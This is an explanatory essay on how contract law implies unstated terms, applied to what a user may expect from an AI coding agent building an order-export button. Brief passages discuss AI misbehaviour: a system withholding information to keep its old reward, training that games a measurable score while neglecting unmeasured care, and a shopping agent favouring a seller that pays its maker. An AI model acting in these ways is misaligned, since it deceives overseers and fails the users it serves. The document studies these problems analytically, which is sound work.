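# Implied terms and unstated standards: how contract law fills gaps in instructions, and what AI agents can be expected to infer

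## What is an implied term?

An implied term is a part of a contract that binds the parties although they never wrote or said it. Every contract leaves things out. In England and the other common-law countries, where judges' decisions built much of the private law, courts have worked out over more than a century when and how they may fill these gaps, and legislatures have filled many by statute. Instructions also leave things out, because a person who gives an order to a builder or an employee expects more than they spell out. People now give such orders to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. How far people can hold an agent to expectations they never stated is an open question, but contract law has a long record of answers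 for human workers and suppliers.

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an AI agent that works on the shop's software, "Add a button that exports customer orders as a CSV file." A CSV (comma-separated values) file is a plain-text table that any spreadsheet program can read, with one row per line and commas between the columns. The user (the person who gives the agent its task) expects at least four things that the instruction doesn't mention. The file should contain all the orders, not just the fifty or so that the web page shows at once. It should open properly, so that a comma in a street address doesn't push the rest of the row one column to the right. Strangers should not be able to get customers' names and addresses, for example through a download link that works without signing in. The rest of the shop, including checkout, should still work as before. Few users would think to write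 any of this down, and most would find it odd if the agent asked.

### Kinds of implied term

Express terms are those the parties wrote or said. Implied terms enter a contract in several ways, each with its own justification. In *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Securities Services Trust Company (Jersey)*, the leading modern English judgment on implied terms, Lord Neuberger (2015) distinguishes two types. A term implied in fact is one the court adds to a particular contract because the parties must have meant it, given the express terms, commercial common sense and the facts both parties knew when they made the contract. A term implied in law attaches to every contract of a certain class, such as employment or the letting of a home, unless the parties expressly exclude it. To imply such a term, the court does not need to ask what the particular parties had in mind.

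Terms implied by statute belong with terms implied in law, since Parliament can attach a term to a class of contracts by an Act just as judges can by a decision. In Britain, statutes impose the seller's duties about the quality of goods and the service provider's duty to work with reasonable care and skill. Terms implied by custom are harder to classify. They rest on the settled practice of a trade or district. In *Hutton v Warren* (1836), for example, a departing farm tenant could claim an allowance for seed and labour because local custom provided for one, though the lease had no such clause. These terms resemble terms implied in law because a custom covers everyone in the trade. But Lord Wilberforce, in a 1976 House of Lords case about a council tower block (reported in the Estates Gazette), justified them by the reasoning behind terms implied in fact, which is that each side already knows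 the practice and would, if asked, agree without hesitation that it was part of the deal.

Implied terms also differ in whether the parties can remove them. A default rule applies unless they agree otherwise, while a mandatory rule applies whatever they agree. Terms that judges imply are generally defaults, but some statutory terms are mandatory. A British employer and worker, for example, cannot lawfully agree on a wage below the national minimum. The same duty can be a default for some parties and mandatory for others. A business selling to another business may exclude its duties of quality if the exclusion is reasonable, but a trader selling to a consumer may not. The shop owner's expectations divide in much the same way. If she writes "only this month's orders", she displaces the expectation that the file will contain everything. She has less freedom over the customers' data, because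 the shop owes its protection to people who took no part in the instruction, and data protection statutes prevent her from waiving much of it.

### The Moorcock

English lawyers usually start with *The Moorcock*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1889. LawTeacher's *The Moorcock (1889)* (2021) sets out the facts. The owners of a ship agreed with a firm of wharfingers (people who run a wharf) to unload her at the firm's jetty on the Thames, where she was bound to settle on the riverbed at low water. The wharfingers did not own or control the riverbed and had not checked whether it was safe for her. It was uneven, and when the tide went out she came down on a ridge and was damaged. Her owners sued for breach of contract, and the wharfingers correctly replied that the contract contained no promise about the ship's safety.

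The court held that the wharfingers had implicitly promised that they had taken reasonable care to find out whether the riverbed was safe for the ship, and that they would warn the owners if it was not. They had done neither, so the owners won. Without an implied term, the wharfingers could have taken money for the berth without anyone having checked the ground on which the ship had to sit. A broader promise that the berth was safe would have made them guarantee ground that belonged to somebody else. Lord Justice Bowen explained that the purpose of such terms was "giving the transaction such efficacy as both parties must have intended", and lawyers have since called this the business efficacy test. He was also concerned about going too far, and wrote that the aim was "not to impose on one side all perils of the transaction".

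Later accounts often overstate *The Moorcock* as a promise of a safe berth. In *George v Coastal Marine 2004 Ltd (t/a Mashfords)*, the owner of the *Bon Ami*, a former fishing vessel, had brought her to a shipyard's tidal berth to clean and paint the hull once the water fell. Overnight she settled across a change in the slope of the seabed, which left a good part of her keel unsupported. The owner argued that the yard had promised a berth fit for the purpose he had made known. Mrs Justice Gloster (2009) rejected this and called the facts "a classic Moorcock situation". She held that the yard had promised to take reasonable care to see that the berth was safe, and to warn the owner if it was unsafe or if nobody had checked it. It mattered to her conclusion that the seabed presumably belonged to the Crown and that nothing showed the yard was responsible for its condition.

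The scope of the term in these cases is as instructive as its existence. An agent that builds the export button does not control the spreadsheet program on the shop owner's computer, so guaranteeing that the file will open everywhere would be like guaranteeing the riverbed. Under the more modest equivalent of the *Moorcock* term, the agent would generate a file from orders that include an awkward address, check that the columns line up, and tell the user if it could not make the check.

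### Liverpool City Council v Irwin

Presumed intention is a good enough basis for implying a term when both sides want the same thing, as a shipowner and a wharfinger both want the ship unloaded, but a poor one when one side would have refused the term if asked. That was the difficulty in *Liverpool City Council v Irwin*, the tower-block case in which Lord Wilberforce spoke.

In July 1966 Mr and Mrs Irwin became tenants of a maisonette on the ninth and tenth floors of Haigh Heights, a block of about 70 dwellings that the council had built after a slum clearance. The two lifts failed continually, sometimes both at once. The staircase, the only other way up, was often unlit and had unguarded holes where it gave access to the rubbish chutes. The Irwins and other tenants stopped paying rent. The council sued in 1973 to evict them, and they counterclaimed for its failure to keep the building in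 repair. Their tenancy document, headed "Conditions of Tenancy", listed what tenants must and must not do but placed no obligations on the council.

A term implied in fact would not help the tenants. Lord Cross imagined a tenant asking the council's official, on the day of the letting, whether the council would be legally liable to keep the lifts working. He thought the official would in all probability have answered "Certainly not", because the council would not have wanted tenants to sue it over damage done by other tenants or their children. He said this answer might be wrong but was not irrational. The majority in the Court of Appeal had also considered five alternative versions of the missing term and rejected them all, because a court cannot say that the parties must have meant a term if it cannot say which one.

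The House of Lords still implied a term, basing it on the relationship between landlord and tenant rather than on their particular bargain. When a landlord lets homes in a high block and keeps control of the stairs, lifts and chutes, nobody can live there unless those parts work. Lord Wilberforce held that a court should read in such obligation "as the nature of the contract itself implicitly requires, no more, no less". The landlord therefore had a duty to take reasonable care to keep the common parts in reasonable repair and usable. This duty is a default rule for lettings of that type, and Lord Cross added that councils that did not want it must expressly exclude it.

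The House firmly rejected Lord Denning's claim, in the Court of Appeal, that judges could imply any term that was reasonable, but the Law Lords did not agree on every step of their own reasoning. Lord Cross thought that a judge laying down a rule for a whole class of contracts will naturally ask whether the term would be reasonable in the general run of cases, which is a looser test than Lord Wilberforce's test of necessity. Lord Salmon found the term necessary in a sense close to that of *The Moorcock*, because without it the whole transaction would be "inefficacious, futile and absurd". He asked whether a pregnant woman with a young child could be expected to climb nine storeys in the pitch dark to reach her home.

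The Irwins gained little from the implied duty of care, because their written claim alleged that the council had an absolute duty to keep the lifts and lights working and never alleged carelessness. Most of the trial evidence had dealt with whether the council was to blame, but Lord Salmon concluded, "with some reluctance and doubt", that it would be unfair to find against the council on a point the Irwins had not pleaded. They did win £5 for their lavatory. The Housing Act 1961 put into leases like theirs an absolute duty to keep sanitary installations "in repair and proper working order". Their cistern flooded the floor when they used it, apparently because of its design, and the council was liable however careful it had been. Their tenancy thus contained two unwritten terms of different strictness, a judge-made duty of care for the stairs and an absolute statutory duty for the cistern.

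Of the shop owner's expectations, the protection of customer data most resembles the duty in *Irwin*, because it does not depend on what she would have said if asked at the time. Anyone who works on software that holds other people's addresses takes on this duty as part of the job, and a shop owner who had never thought about privacy would still be entitled to expect it.

### Interpreting words and adding a term

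Sometimes an apparent gap in a contract is a question about what its words mean. Courts treat the two differently, and the lease in the *Marks and Spencer* case raised both. The tenant had to pay rent in quarterly instalments in advance, "yearly and proportionately for any part of a year". It paid the full quarter's rent in December 2011, used its right to end the lease on 24 January 2012, and wanted back the rent for the two months after it had left. Both sides accepted that the word "proportionately" did not entitle it to a refund. The word would have reduced the last instalment if the lease had run its full term to February 2018, because everyone would have known the end date when the rent fell due. In December 2011, the early ending still depended on a further payment that the tenant had not yet made. Since interpreting the existing words did not give the tenant a refund, it asked the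 court to add a new term requiring one, and the Supreme Court declined.

Lord Neuberger insisted that interpreting a contract's express words and implying a term are different processes under different rules. A court first settles what the express words mean and then asks whether anything is missing, because it may not add a term that contradicts an express one. Implying a term also requires much more justification, so courts apply strict tests before doing it. Neuberger quoted an earlier judge, Sir Thomas Bingham, who called it "a different and altogether more ambitious undertaking" than resolving an ambiguity.

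Not everyone accepts the separation. In a 2009 appeal from Belize, Lord Hoffmann argued that there is "only one question", which is what the document as a whole would mean to a reasonable reader who knew the background. On that view, an implied term only spells out what is already there. Neuberger later treated this as no more than "a characteristically inspired discussion". McCunn (2016), in *Belize It or Not*, argues that the return to two separate processes was a step backwards. Hoffmann's view has some force, since both processes draw on the words, the circumstances known to both sides, and commercial common sense. In many disputes the distinction makes no difference. It matters when the words don't settle the question and several sensible terms could fill the gap, because a court that thinks it is only interpreting may choose one without noticing that it has made a choice.

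The instruction about the button raises both kinds of question. Whether "customer orders" includes cancelled orders, or only the fifty on the screen, depends on what those two words mean in that shop. Whether the file has to open properly is also partly a question of meaning, since a file with misaligned columns is arguably not a CSV file of the orders. But even a generous reading of the eleven words won't produce a rule about who may use the download link or about leaving the checkout alone. An agent that meets those expectations has added something to its instructions, as the court did in the cases of the ship and the tower block.

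### The specification an agent works from

An agent's specification, meaning everything that tells it what to do, usually has several layers. The first is the prompt, which is the text the user types. The project may also have tests, small programs that run the software and check whether it behaves as expected. The project's own files show how earlier buttons were built, and they often include a repository instruction file, a text file with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that tells coding agents the project's rules. The developer, the company that made the model or the product, also sets rules, some of which the user cannot switch off. These layers resemble a contract, with an order, standing terms, a few mandatory rules, and gaps between them. But the user and the agent have not made a contract. The agent is not a legal person, so it can make no binding promise and pay no damages,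 and any contract the user has is with the company that supplies it. An agent's implied terms are therefore a legal idea borrowed to decide what a user may reasonably expect without having asked for it.

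## Why are instructions incomplete, and who should fill the gaps?

The shop owner's eleven words left out most of what would make the export button any good, though she wasn't being careless. Economists have studied the same problem in contracts since the 1970s. They compare real contracts with an ideal, the complete contingent contract, which would settle what each side must do and what it receives in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons nobody manages to write one and looks for a counterpart to each in the design of AI systems. The paper considers systems that learn by reinforcement, which means they try out actions and a reward function, a formula the designers choose, gives each action a numerical score.

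### Why contracts and rewards have gaps

Some gaps exist because people can't foresee everything. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete until a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Similarly, a designer writes a reward that leaves out situations they never imagined, and the system may then do damage they would have forbidden. Other gaps are deliberate. The parties could anticipate a contingency and draft a clause for it, but the work would cost more than the clause is worth. Engineers likewise leave out cases that aren't worth the time to specify.

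Contracts also omit matters that a court could not check at reasonable cost. A homeowner cares whether her builder is courteous and gives helpful advice, but she could hardly prove in court that he fell short. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare these omissions to rewards that nobody yet knows how to build. An engineer can score a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but will struggle to score how well it accommodates other drivers. This parallel is looser than the first two, because the court lacks evidence, whereas the engineer doesn't know how to write the reward.

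Sometimes the parties leave a point open on purpose because they will know more later, and they expect to renegotiate or let a judge decide. AI designers do something similar when they release a system with a rough reward that they plan to revise. They then have to ask how much harm the rough version could do in the meantime.

The last reason is that people sometimes leave terms out strategically. A customer who would be ruined by late delivery may not ask for a clause about it, because asking would reveal this and the seller might raise the price. The two authors concede that this reason applies less easily to AI, because designers don't bargain with a machine over its reward. The closest current practice is hiding some information from a system during training so that what it learns will also work in a different setting. More speculatively, an advanced system that predicted a change to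 its reward might withhold information to keep the old one.

They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". A gap in a reward does wider damage than a gap in an instruction, because it affects how the system behaves on every later job, while the shop owner's omissions affect one button. But the first two reasons apply fully to her. Typing takes time, and much of the point of handing over a task is not having to think of everything. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models. A complete contract would need the right reward for every possible pair of an input and an output, and there are far too many outputs to go through. The paper calls the implications for language models "underexplored", so on this point the analogy was still mostly theoretical seven years later.

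### Two kinds of default rule

The obvious way to fill a gap is with the term most people in that position would have wanted, which lawyers call a majoritarian default. In a 1989 article in the Yale Law Journal, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner explained why a court should sometimes choose a term that at least one side will dislike instead. They called this a penalty default. It gives the party who would lose by it a reason to raise the issue before the deal is done.

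In American sales law, for example, courts supply a reasonable price if a contract for goods omits one, but they generally refuse to enforce a contract that omits the quantity. Neither party wants an unenforceable contract, so they write the quantity down, which is far easier for them than it is for a judge to reconstruct it afterwards. Ayres and Gertner read the English case of *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854) in a similar way. A carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken crankshaft while the mill stood idle, and the court refused the millers their lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect such a loss. Under that rule, a miller with a lot at stake has a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

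An example with invented numbers shows when each kind of rule is cheaper. Suppose 100 shop owners ask an agent for the export button and none mentions cancelled orders. Eighty want those orders in the file and twenty don't. Adding a sentence to the instruction costs an owner £1 of her time, and sorting out the wrong file costs £30.

Suppose 100 owners each ask an agent for a file of orders, and 20 of them want cancelled orders left out. Writing a sentence to settle the point costs an owner £1, and getting the wrong file costs £30. Under a majoritarian rule, the agent includes cancelled orders unless the owner says otherwise. If the 20 know this, each adds a sentence, and the total cost is £20. Under a penalty rule, the agent builds nothing until the owner has settled the point, so all 100 write the sentence and the total is £100. But if the 20 don't know what the agent will assume, under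 the majoritarian rule they say nothing and get the wrong file, which costs £600 in total, so the penalty rule is much cheaper. When the minority is uninformed, the penalty rule costs less whenever the minority's share multiplied by the cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of speaking. Here that is £6 against £1. If only two owners in 100 wanted cancelled orders left out, it would be 60p against £1, and the agent should go ahead without asking.

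This ranking depends on how much the extra sentence costs. If it cost £7 instead of £1, the penalty rule would cost more than the alternative, £700 against £600, even with the twenty uninformed. Ayres made this point when he answered a critic of economic models of contract law, writing that he and Gertner had already shown that the best rule can depend on subtle differences in the parties' costs of contracting. A developer who sets an agent's defaults also doesn't know whether the minority is 20 per cent or 2. Schwartz and Scott (2016) argue that the drafters of default rules lack the local knowledge that efficient rules require, and so supply broad standards instead. A company that writes one set of defaults for shops, laboratories and law firms is in much the same position.

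A penalty default draws out information only if it falls on the party who has it. When a user instructs an agent, each has part of the information. The shop owner knows what the file is for and whether her accountant wants the cancelled orders. The agent has read the code, so it knows the technical facts, for example that the addresses contain commas or that the download link works without signing in. Penalizing the owner for not mentioning cancelled orders will get a useful answer, but penalizing her for not mentioning the link won't, because she doesn't know there is a question about it. To draw out the technical facts, the penalty would have to fall on the agent, and that works only if the agent has something to lose.

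### Paying for the part that can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how stronger rewards can backfire as a way to get the unstated parts of a job done. One of its cases is a contractor who remodels a home. He gives attention t₁ to courtesy, detail and advice, which nobody can measure, and t₂ to things like finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure. She pays him w = αx + β, where x is his measured performance, β is a fixed sum and α is the strength of the bonus.

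The model rests on three assumptions. The contractor finds effort equally burdensome wherever he spends it, so only the total t₁ + t₂ matters to him. He is content to work up to a certain amount without a bonus. And a job done with no care is worth nothing to the homeowner, even if it is finished on time.

If α is zero, the contractor works as much as he is content to and doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he follows the homeowner's wishes and she gets some care and some punctuality. If α is even slightly above zero, every hour he moves from care to punctuality earns him more and takes no extra effort, so he moves all of them and the job becomes worthless to her. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even when the contractor doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this explained why home-remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion, although delays are common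 and disruptive. Commercial building contracts often do reward it, because the work is more standardised and the buyer can monitor its quality.

Under less extreme assumptions, the bonus shrinks but doesn't disappear. With one measured and one unmeasured task, the best bonus is proportional to B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the value of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the unmeasured task gets harder as the agent does more of it. If the tasks compete for attention, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should fall, but if doing one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should rise. So the case for paying teachers by test scores depends partly on whether drilling basic skills crowds out the teaching of higher-order thinking or helps it.

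Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to an AI told to fetch coffee. It has two tasks, fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room, and only the first is easy to score. They infer that designers should sometimes reward the measurable part less than they could, or not at all. For a coding agent, the measurable part is whether the tests pass, and the unmeasured part includes whether the next programmer can follow the code.

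The comparison with software isn't exact, because the contractor has limited attention and dislikes working past a certain point, while software has no such dislike. Still, training pushes a system towards whatever the score measures, and nothing in the score prevents it from neglecting the rest. The fixed wage also works only because the contractor will do decent work without a bonus. A system trained on reward alone doesn't start with that willingness, though a language model may have something like it, because it learns from a great deal of human writing before any reward training.

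### The boxes and the vase

If neither longer contracts nor stronger rewards close the gaps, something outside the bargain must fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make this argument with an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to move boxes across a room with no obstacles. When its owners put it to work, a vase of water stands in the path it learned. The robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A general penalty for disturbing the surroundings is a clumsy fix, because moving boxes also disturbs them.

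Now suppose the owners hire a person on the same terms, so much per box, with no mention of vases and none in the room on the day she is hired. If a vase later appears in her way, she walks round it. According to the paper, this is because her contract includes an implied term that penalises breaking the vase, as well as the stated terms about boxes. She might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad name among employers, or feel ashamed and incompetent. Both sides know this when they make the deal, so her employer can safely leave vases out. She can also rely on others to read only so much into the contract. They would expect her to avoid breaking things, but not to finish the job after her employer has locked her out.

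From this they conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people actually value, will need norms from outside the reward that designers write for a particular task. They consider loading a community's norms into the machine as hopeless as writing a complete contract. The right answer about the vase changes with the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. The robot would need the human worker's ability to predict, in context, what the people around it would condemn. They distinguish this from learning an individual's preferences, because the robot would be learning a group's pattern of judgement.

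The conjecture has the same structure as the duty in *Irwin*, where the council's obligation to maintain the stairs came from the kind of relationship between landlord and tenant, not from anything the council had wanted. The conjecture explains less well why a person or machine that has identified the norm would act on it.

### What replaces damages, dismissal and shame?

An AI agent can't pay damages for the vase, and if an angry user cancels the subscription, the company loses the income. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that external penalties "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context".

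They look instead to the penalties people internalise. Children learn early to criticise those who break the rules of a game, and adults feel guilty when they merely imagine being judged, which Adam Smith described as seeing one's own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator". The engineering equivalent would be a loss, a negative score, whenever the system predicts that people would judge an action wrong in its context.

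Engineers mostly have to apply that substitute penalty in training, before the agent sees the room, whereas an employer or a court reacts after a vase has fallen, even if it is a kind that nobody had thought of. If the penalty is a list of forbidden acts, it will have gaps for the same reasons contracts do. A prediction of disapproval can cover vases that are on no list, but it is only as good as the predictor. It also has to compete with a reward for boxes, which is much easier to measure because boxes can be counted. On Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, a strong reward for boxes will tend to crowd out the prediction.

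This is more serious if the worker walks round the vase because she fears the consequences, since an agent that merely recognises the norm lacks that motive. But most people would step round a stranger's vase with nobody watching, because they understand that its owner doesn't want it broken. The court in *The Moorcock* likewise asked what both parties must have intended, and damages came afterwards, so the content of an implied term doesn't depend on the worker's fear of a penalty. The contract analogy therefore explains well what an agent should be held to, but less well why it would comply. Damages and lost business do still affect the company that supplies the agent, and a company that expects to pay has a reason to train its agents better, but the improvement would come only in the next version, after the vase is broken.

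*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that firms govern AI agents through legally enforceable contracts, as they already govern people, so that control doesn't depend on the agent's "benevolence or preference". If the constraint is external, it matters little that the agent feels no shame. But the proposal relies on freely bargained and properly drafted contracts, and the original problem was incomplete drafting. If a contract about boxes leaves out vases, someone must still supply the missing term, and a judge will do so only after something breaks.

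Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, turn to agency law, the rules on people who act for others. Such a person has implied authority to do things that the task requires but nobody mentioned, and Riedl and Desai compare this with an AI system that works from an imperfectly stated objective. Agency law is also much concerned with loyalty, disclosure and the third parties an agent deals with. Riedl and Desai find that computer science has paid these little attention, and argue that this can lead to unintended effects when AI agents shop for people. For example, if a user tells an agent to buy a printer and names no shop, the agent could choose a decent printer and still favour a seller that pays the agent's maker. The vase example doesn't test for this, because nobody in it gains from a broken vase.

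## What must be delivered when the order does not say?

In Britain and the United States, statutes require a business that sells goods, such as a printer, to meet a standard of quality even if neither party mentions one. The seller has a further duty if the buyer tells it about a special purpose. A business that supplies a service, such as design or repair, usually owes only reasonable care and skill. Writing software to order falls somewhere between selling goods and supplying a service, so how much a user can expect from an agent that does it depends partly on which duty is the better comparison.

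### Quality

In Britain, the seller's basic duty comes from section 14 of the Sale of Goods Act 1979. Goods that a business sells must be of satisfactory quality, meaning that they "meet the standard that a reasonable person would regard as satisfactory". That person takes account of the seller's description, the price if relevant, and the other circumstances. The Act lists factors that can count: fitness for all the purposes for which businesses commonly supply such goods, appearance and finish, freedom from minor defects, safety, and durability. Consumers now have similar rights under the Consumer Rights Act 2015.

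Until 1995 the test was "merchantable quality", which depended more on the market than on the buyer. In a House of Lords case about poultry feed, Lord Reid took the phrase to mean "commercially saleable". *Buyer's Remedies*, on legalguide.ie, quotes his view that if dealers commonly sold several qualities under one description, the lowest was good enough unless the buyer asked for better.

American law has stayed closer to the older test. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute that the states have enacted with small variations. Its section 2-314 applies to sellers who are merchants in the kind of goods sold. In New York's version, as published on the State Senate's website, the goods must at least "pass without objection in the trade under the contract description" and be fit for their ordinary purposes. Interchangeable goods, such as grain, must also be of fair average quality.

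Under both statutes, the buyer doesn't have to explain what she wants the goods for, and the seller's care makes no difference. If a new kettle leaks, the shop is in breach even if it could not have found the flaw.

For the export button, quality depends on what people ordinarily do with a list of orders. They open it in a spreadsheet, sort it, search it and add up a column. Misaligned columns interfere with all of these uses. A file of only fifty orders also doesn't match the description "customer orders". A column headed "cust_nm" is a smaller flaw, one of finish. The owner would probably accept it in a tool for her own staff, but not in a file that her customers download.

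The British statute also has an exception for defects that the seller specifically drew to the buyer's attention before the contract. An agent could do the equivalent by telling the owner, before it starts work, that orders from before 2022 are in an old database and won't be in the file. She can then accept the limit or change the job. Telling her after the work is finished is still useful, but she no longer has the choice that a buyer has under the exception.

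### Fitness for a particular purpose

The quality duty covers common uses. For anything more particular, section 14(3) of the British Act requires the buyer to make the purpose known, "expressly or by implication". The goods must then be reasonably fit for that purpose, even if it is unusual. The duty does not arise if the circumstances show that the buyer did not rely on the seller's skill or judgment, or that relying on it was unreasonable.

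American law has the same two conditions, with a slight difference of emphasis. Section 2-315 of the Code, as published by the Massachusetts General Court, applies where the seller "has reason to know" both the purpose and the buyer's reliance, even if the seller did not actually know of them. The *Sales and Leases Outline*, a study guide for American law students, explains that a buyer who states the purpose implies that she is relying on the seller. In England, according to the law firm CMS, once the purpose is known the seller avoids liability only by proving that the buyer did not rely on the seller or could not reasonably have done so.

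A buyer may have to be quite specific about what the goods are for. In the House of Lords' 1971 decision in *Christopher Hill Ltd v Ashington Piggeries Ltd*, Viscount Dilhorne considered a customer who asks a shop for animal food. He thought that this customer had not made a particular purpose known unless he said which animals he wanted to feed. The buyer also bears the risk of an abnormal purpose that nobody mentions. In a 1996 case, replacement camshafts kept failing in a fishing boat because of some peculiarity of that boat, and the seller was not liable. Lord Steyn reasoned that a buyer who hasn't communicated the purpose properly can't reasonably rely on the seller to meet it.

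But the buyer does not have to spell out what the seller could easily foresee. Humphreys' *Sale of goods*, a law firm's case note, describes a dispute over plumbing valves that the trial judge found unfit for their purpose because they didn't match the adaptors the buyer was likely to use with them. Much the same applies to a file and the program that opens it. An owner who asks for a CSV file has implied that she'll open it in a common spreadsheet program, but not that she'll feed it into a stock-control system from 1998.

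This duty adds almost nothing to the order for the export button, because the instruction gives no purpose beyond the ordinary one. That is arguable if the agent has come across a purpose elsewhere. For example, if the project's list of outstanding tasks includes the entry "courier needs weekly order file", then under the American wording the agent might well have reason to know what the button is for.

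### The propeller and the mink

Many buyers specify part of what they want and leave the rest to the seller. The leading case is *Cammell Laird & Co v Manganese Bronze and Brass Co*, which the House of Lords decided in 1934. The shipbuilder Cammell Laird ordered a bronze propeller for a particular ship. The order, reproduced in the Lloyd's Law Reports headnote, called for four blades, a diameter of 16 feet, a pitch of 11 feet (roughly, how far the propeller advances in one turn) and a total blade area of 80 square feet. It also gave the engine's power and speed, referred the maker to a drawing, and required edges "brought up to fine lines". The propeller was too noisy at low speeds in that ship, and Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, refused to give the ship an unqualified class. Cammell Laird rejected the propeller. The maker supplied two more, and Cammell Laird accepted the second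 of these.

Mr Justice Roche, who tried the case, found that the root cause of the trouble was the shape of the blades. According to the Lloyd's Law Reports note of the trial, he held that the letters between the parties had made the purpose known by implication and showed that the buyer was relying on the maker's skill. The House of Lords also decided for the buyer. The buyer's many measurements had fixed the size of the propeller but not every curve, and the defect was in a feature that the maker, as the expert, should have got right. Although the maker had kept to the measurements, it was responsible for what the buyer had left to its skill, which would have been much less if the buyer had specified everything.

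In the *Ashington Piggeries* case, the House of Lords divided responsibility between a buyer who specified a recipe and the seller who made it up. Mr Udall, an expert on mink farming, devised a formula for mink food, and his company ordered the food from Christopher Hill Ltd. According to Lord Hodson's speech, which vLex publishes, Christopher Hill was then making 167 kinds of animal feed but had no experience of mink. It supplied the ingredients, which were to be the best available. In 1961 mink on farms across the country began dying of liver disease because a preservative had produced a toxin in a batch of Norwegian herring meal. Mr Udall was responsible for whether the formula suited mink, but he had relied on Christopher Hill for sound ingredients, and the House of Lords held the company liable. Its ignorance of mink was no defence, because choosing herring meal was part of its ordinary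 trade.

A buyer who relies on the seller only in part can also lose. In Estates Gazette's report of *Jewson Ltd v Boyhan*, a 2003 appeal, the developer Thomas Kelly was converting a building into flats and installed electric boilers that the seller's representative had recommended. Nothing was wrong with the boilers themselves, but they gave the flats very low energy ratings. Kelly said he couldn't sell the flats individually and had to dispose of the whole project at a loss. The trial judge found for Kelly, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Kelly had relied on the seller for the qualities of the boilers, but he had never described his flats to it, and the boilers' effect on the flats' ratings was a matter for a developer and his own advisers.

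These cases suit instructions to an agent better than a simple test of whether the user relied on the agent. If the owner writes "put the button at the top right of the orders page and call it Export", she takes responsibility for the button's position and name but leaves the agent to decide how the exported file handles commas, accented letters and very long lists. An agent that followed her two directions exactly but garbled the addresses would be in the propeller maker's position.

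### Promising care instead of a result

For services, the duty concerns how the work is done. Section 13 of the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 requires a business that supplies a service to "carry out the service with reasonable care and skill". In the United States, the Code's sales rules cover only goods, but state courts commonly imply a duty to do the work in a workmanlike manner, as a competent member of the trade would. A supplier who works to that standard has kept its promise even if the work fails.

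For professionals, English courts use the test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures when a doctor gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether to use one. Mr Justice McNair told the jury to apply the standard of an ordinary skilled practitioner in the same speciality, and said that a doctor was not negligent if he followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepted. The jury found for the hospital. It is less clear whose ordinary skill an AI agent should have to match.

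Lord Denning explained why a professional's duty differs from a seller's by saying that a surgeon doesn't promise a cure and a solicitor doesn't promise to win the case. These outcomes depend on the patient's body, or on the judge and the other side, and a professional who guaranteed them would be acting as an insurer and would have to charge like one. But a professional who supplies a thing for a known purpose can be liable if it isn't fit for that purpose. In a 1943 case, a dentist was liable for false teeth that didn't fit, even though he had made them with reasonable care.

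It is harder to decide whether a bespoke system counts as goods, and the answer can determine what the supplier owes, as it did in *Trebor Bassett v ADT* (2012). ADT supplied a fire suppression system for a popcorn line, for £9,000 according to Mondaq, and a fire that started in a hopper destroyed the factory. The owners argued that the system was goods and had to be fit for its purpose. The Court of Appeal accepted that the components were goods but held that the system as a whole was not, so ADT owed only reasonable care in designing it. *Out of the frying pan*, in The In-House Lawyer, predicted that the result would lead customers to draft tighter contracts.

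A button written for one shop looks more like ADT's design than like a boxed product. If a freelance programmer had done the job, an English court would probably require him to use reasonable care and skill. The court would look at how he worked, such as whether he read the shop's existing code, ran its tests and tried an address with a comma in it. If the columns were misaligned because of an obscure fault in another company's code that no competent programmer would have suspected, he would not be in breach, but a seller of the same file would be, if a file counted as goods.

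### The warehouse floor

A professional can still end up promising a result. In *Greaves & Co (Contractors) Ltd v Baynham, Meikle & Partners* (1975), an oil company ordered a factory and warehouse from Greaves, a building contractor, in a package deal that included the design. Greaves hired the engineers Baynham, Meikle & Partners to design the structure. The engineers knew that fork-lift trucks would carry drums of oil across the first floor. The method of construction was new to England, and the British Standards Institution had warned that moving loads could cause serious vibration in such floors. Within a few months the floor began to crack, and workers complained that it was dangerous. Repairs might have cost £100,000.

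Greaves accepted that it was liable to Duckhams, because a contractor that sells a whole building on these terms promises one that is fit for its purpose. It then claimed the money from the engineers. As the Estates Gazette reported, the Court of Appeal held that the engineers had impliedly promised a floor that loaded trucks could use. The promise came from the dealings between the parties and from what Mr Baynham had said under cross-examination.

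The three judges kept the decision narrow. The trial judge had thought the engineers' knowledge of the purpose and the warning put them under a higher duty than other professionals owe. Lord Denning rejected this and said the duty of care is the same for everyone. Lord Justice Geoffrey Lane called it "totally unfounded" to suggest that every consulting engineer guarantees the result by implication of law. The promise was a term implied in fact, for this job only. Such cases remain uncommon, and CMS's *Professional appointments* advises that only extremely clear words will turn a professional's duty of care into a promise of a result.

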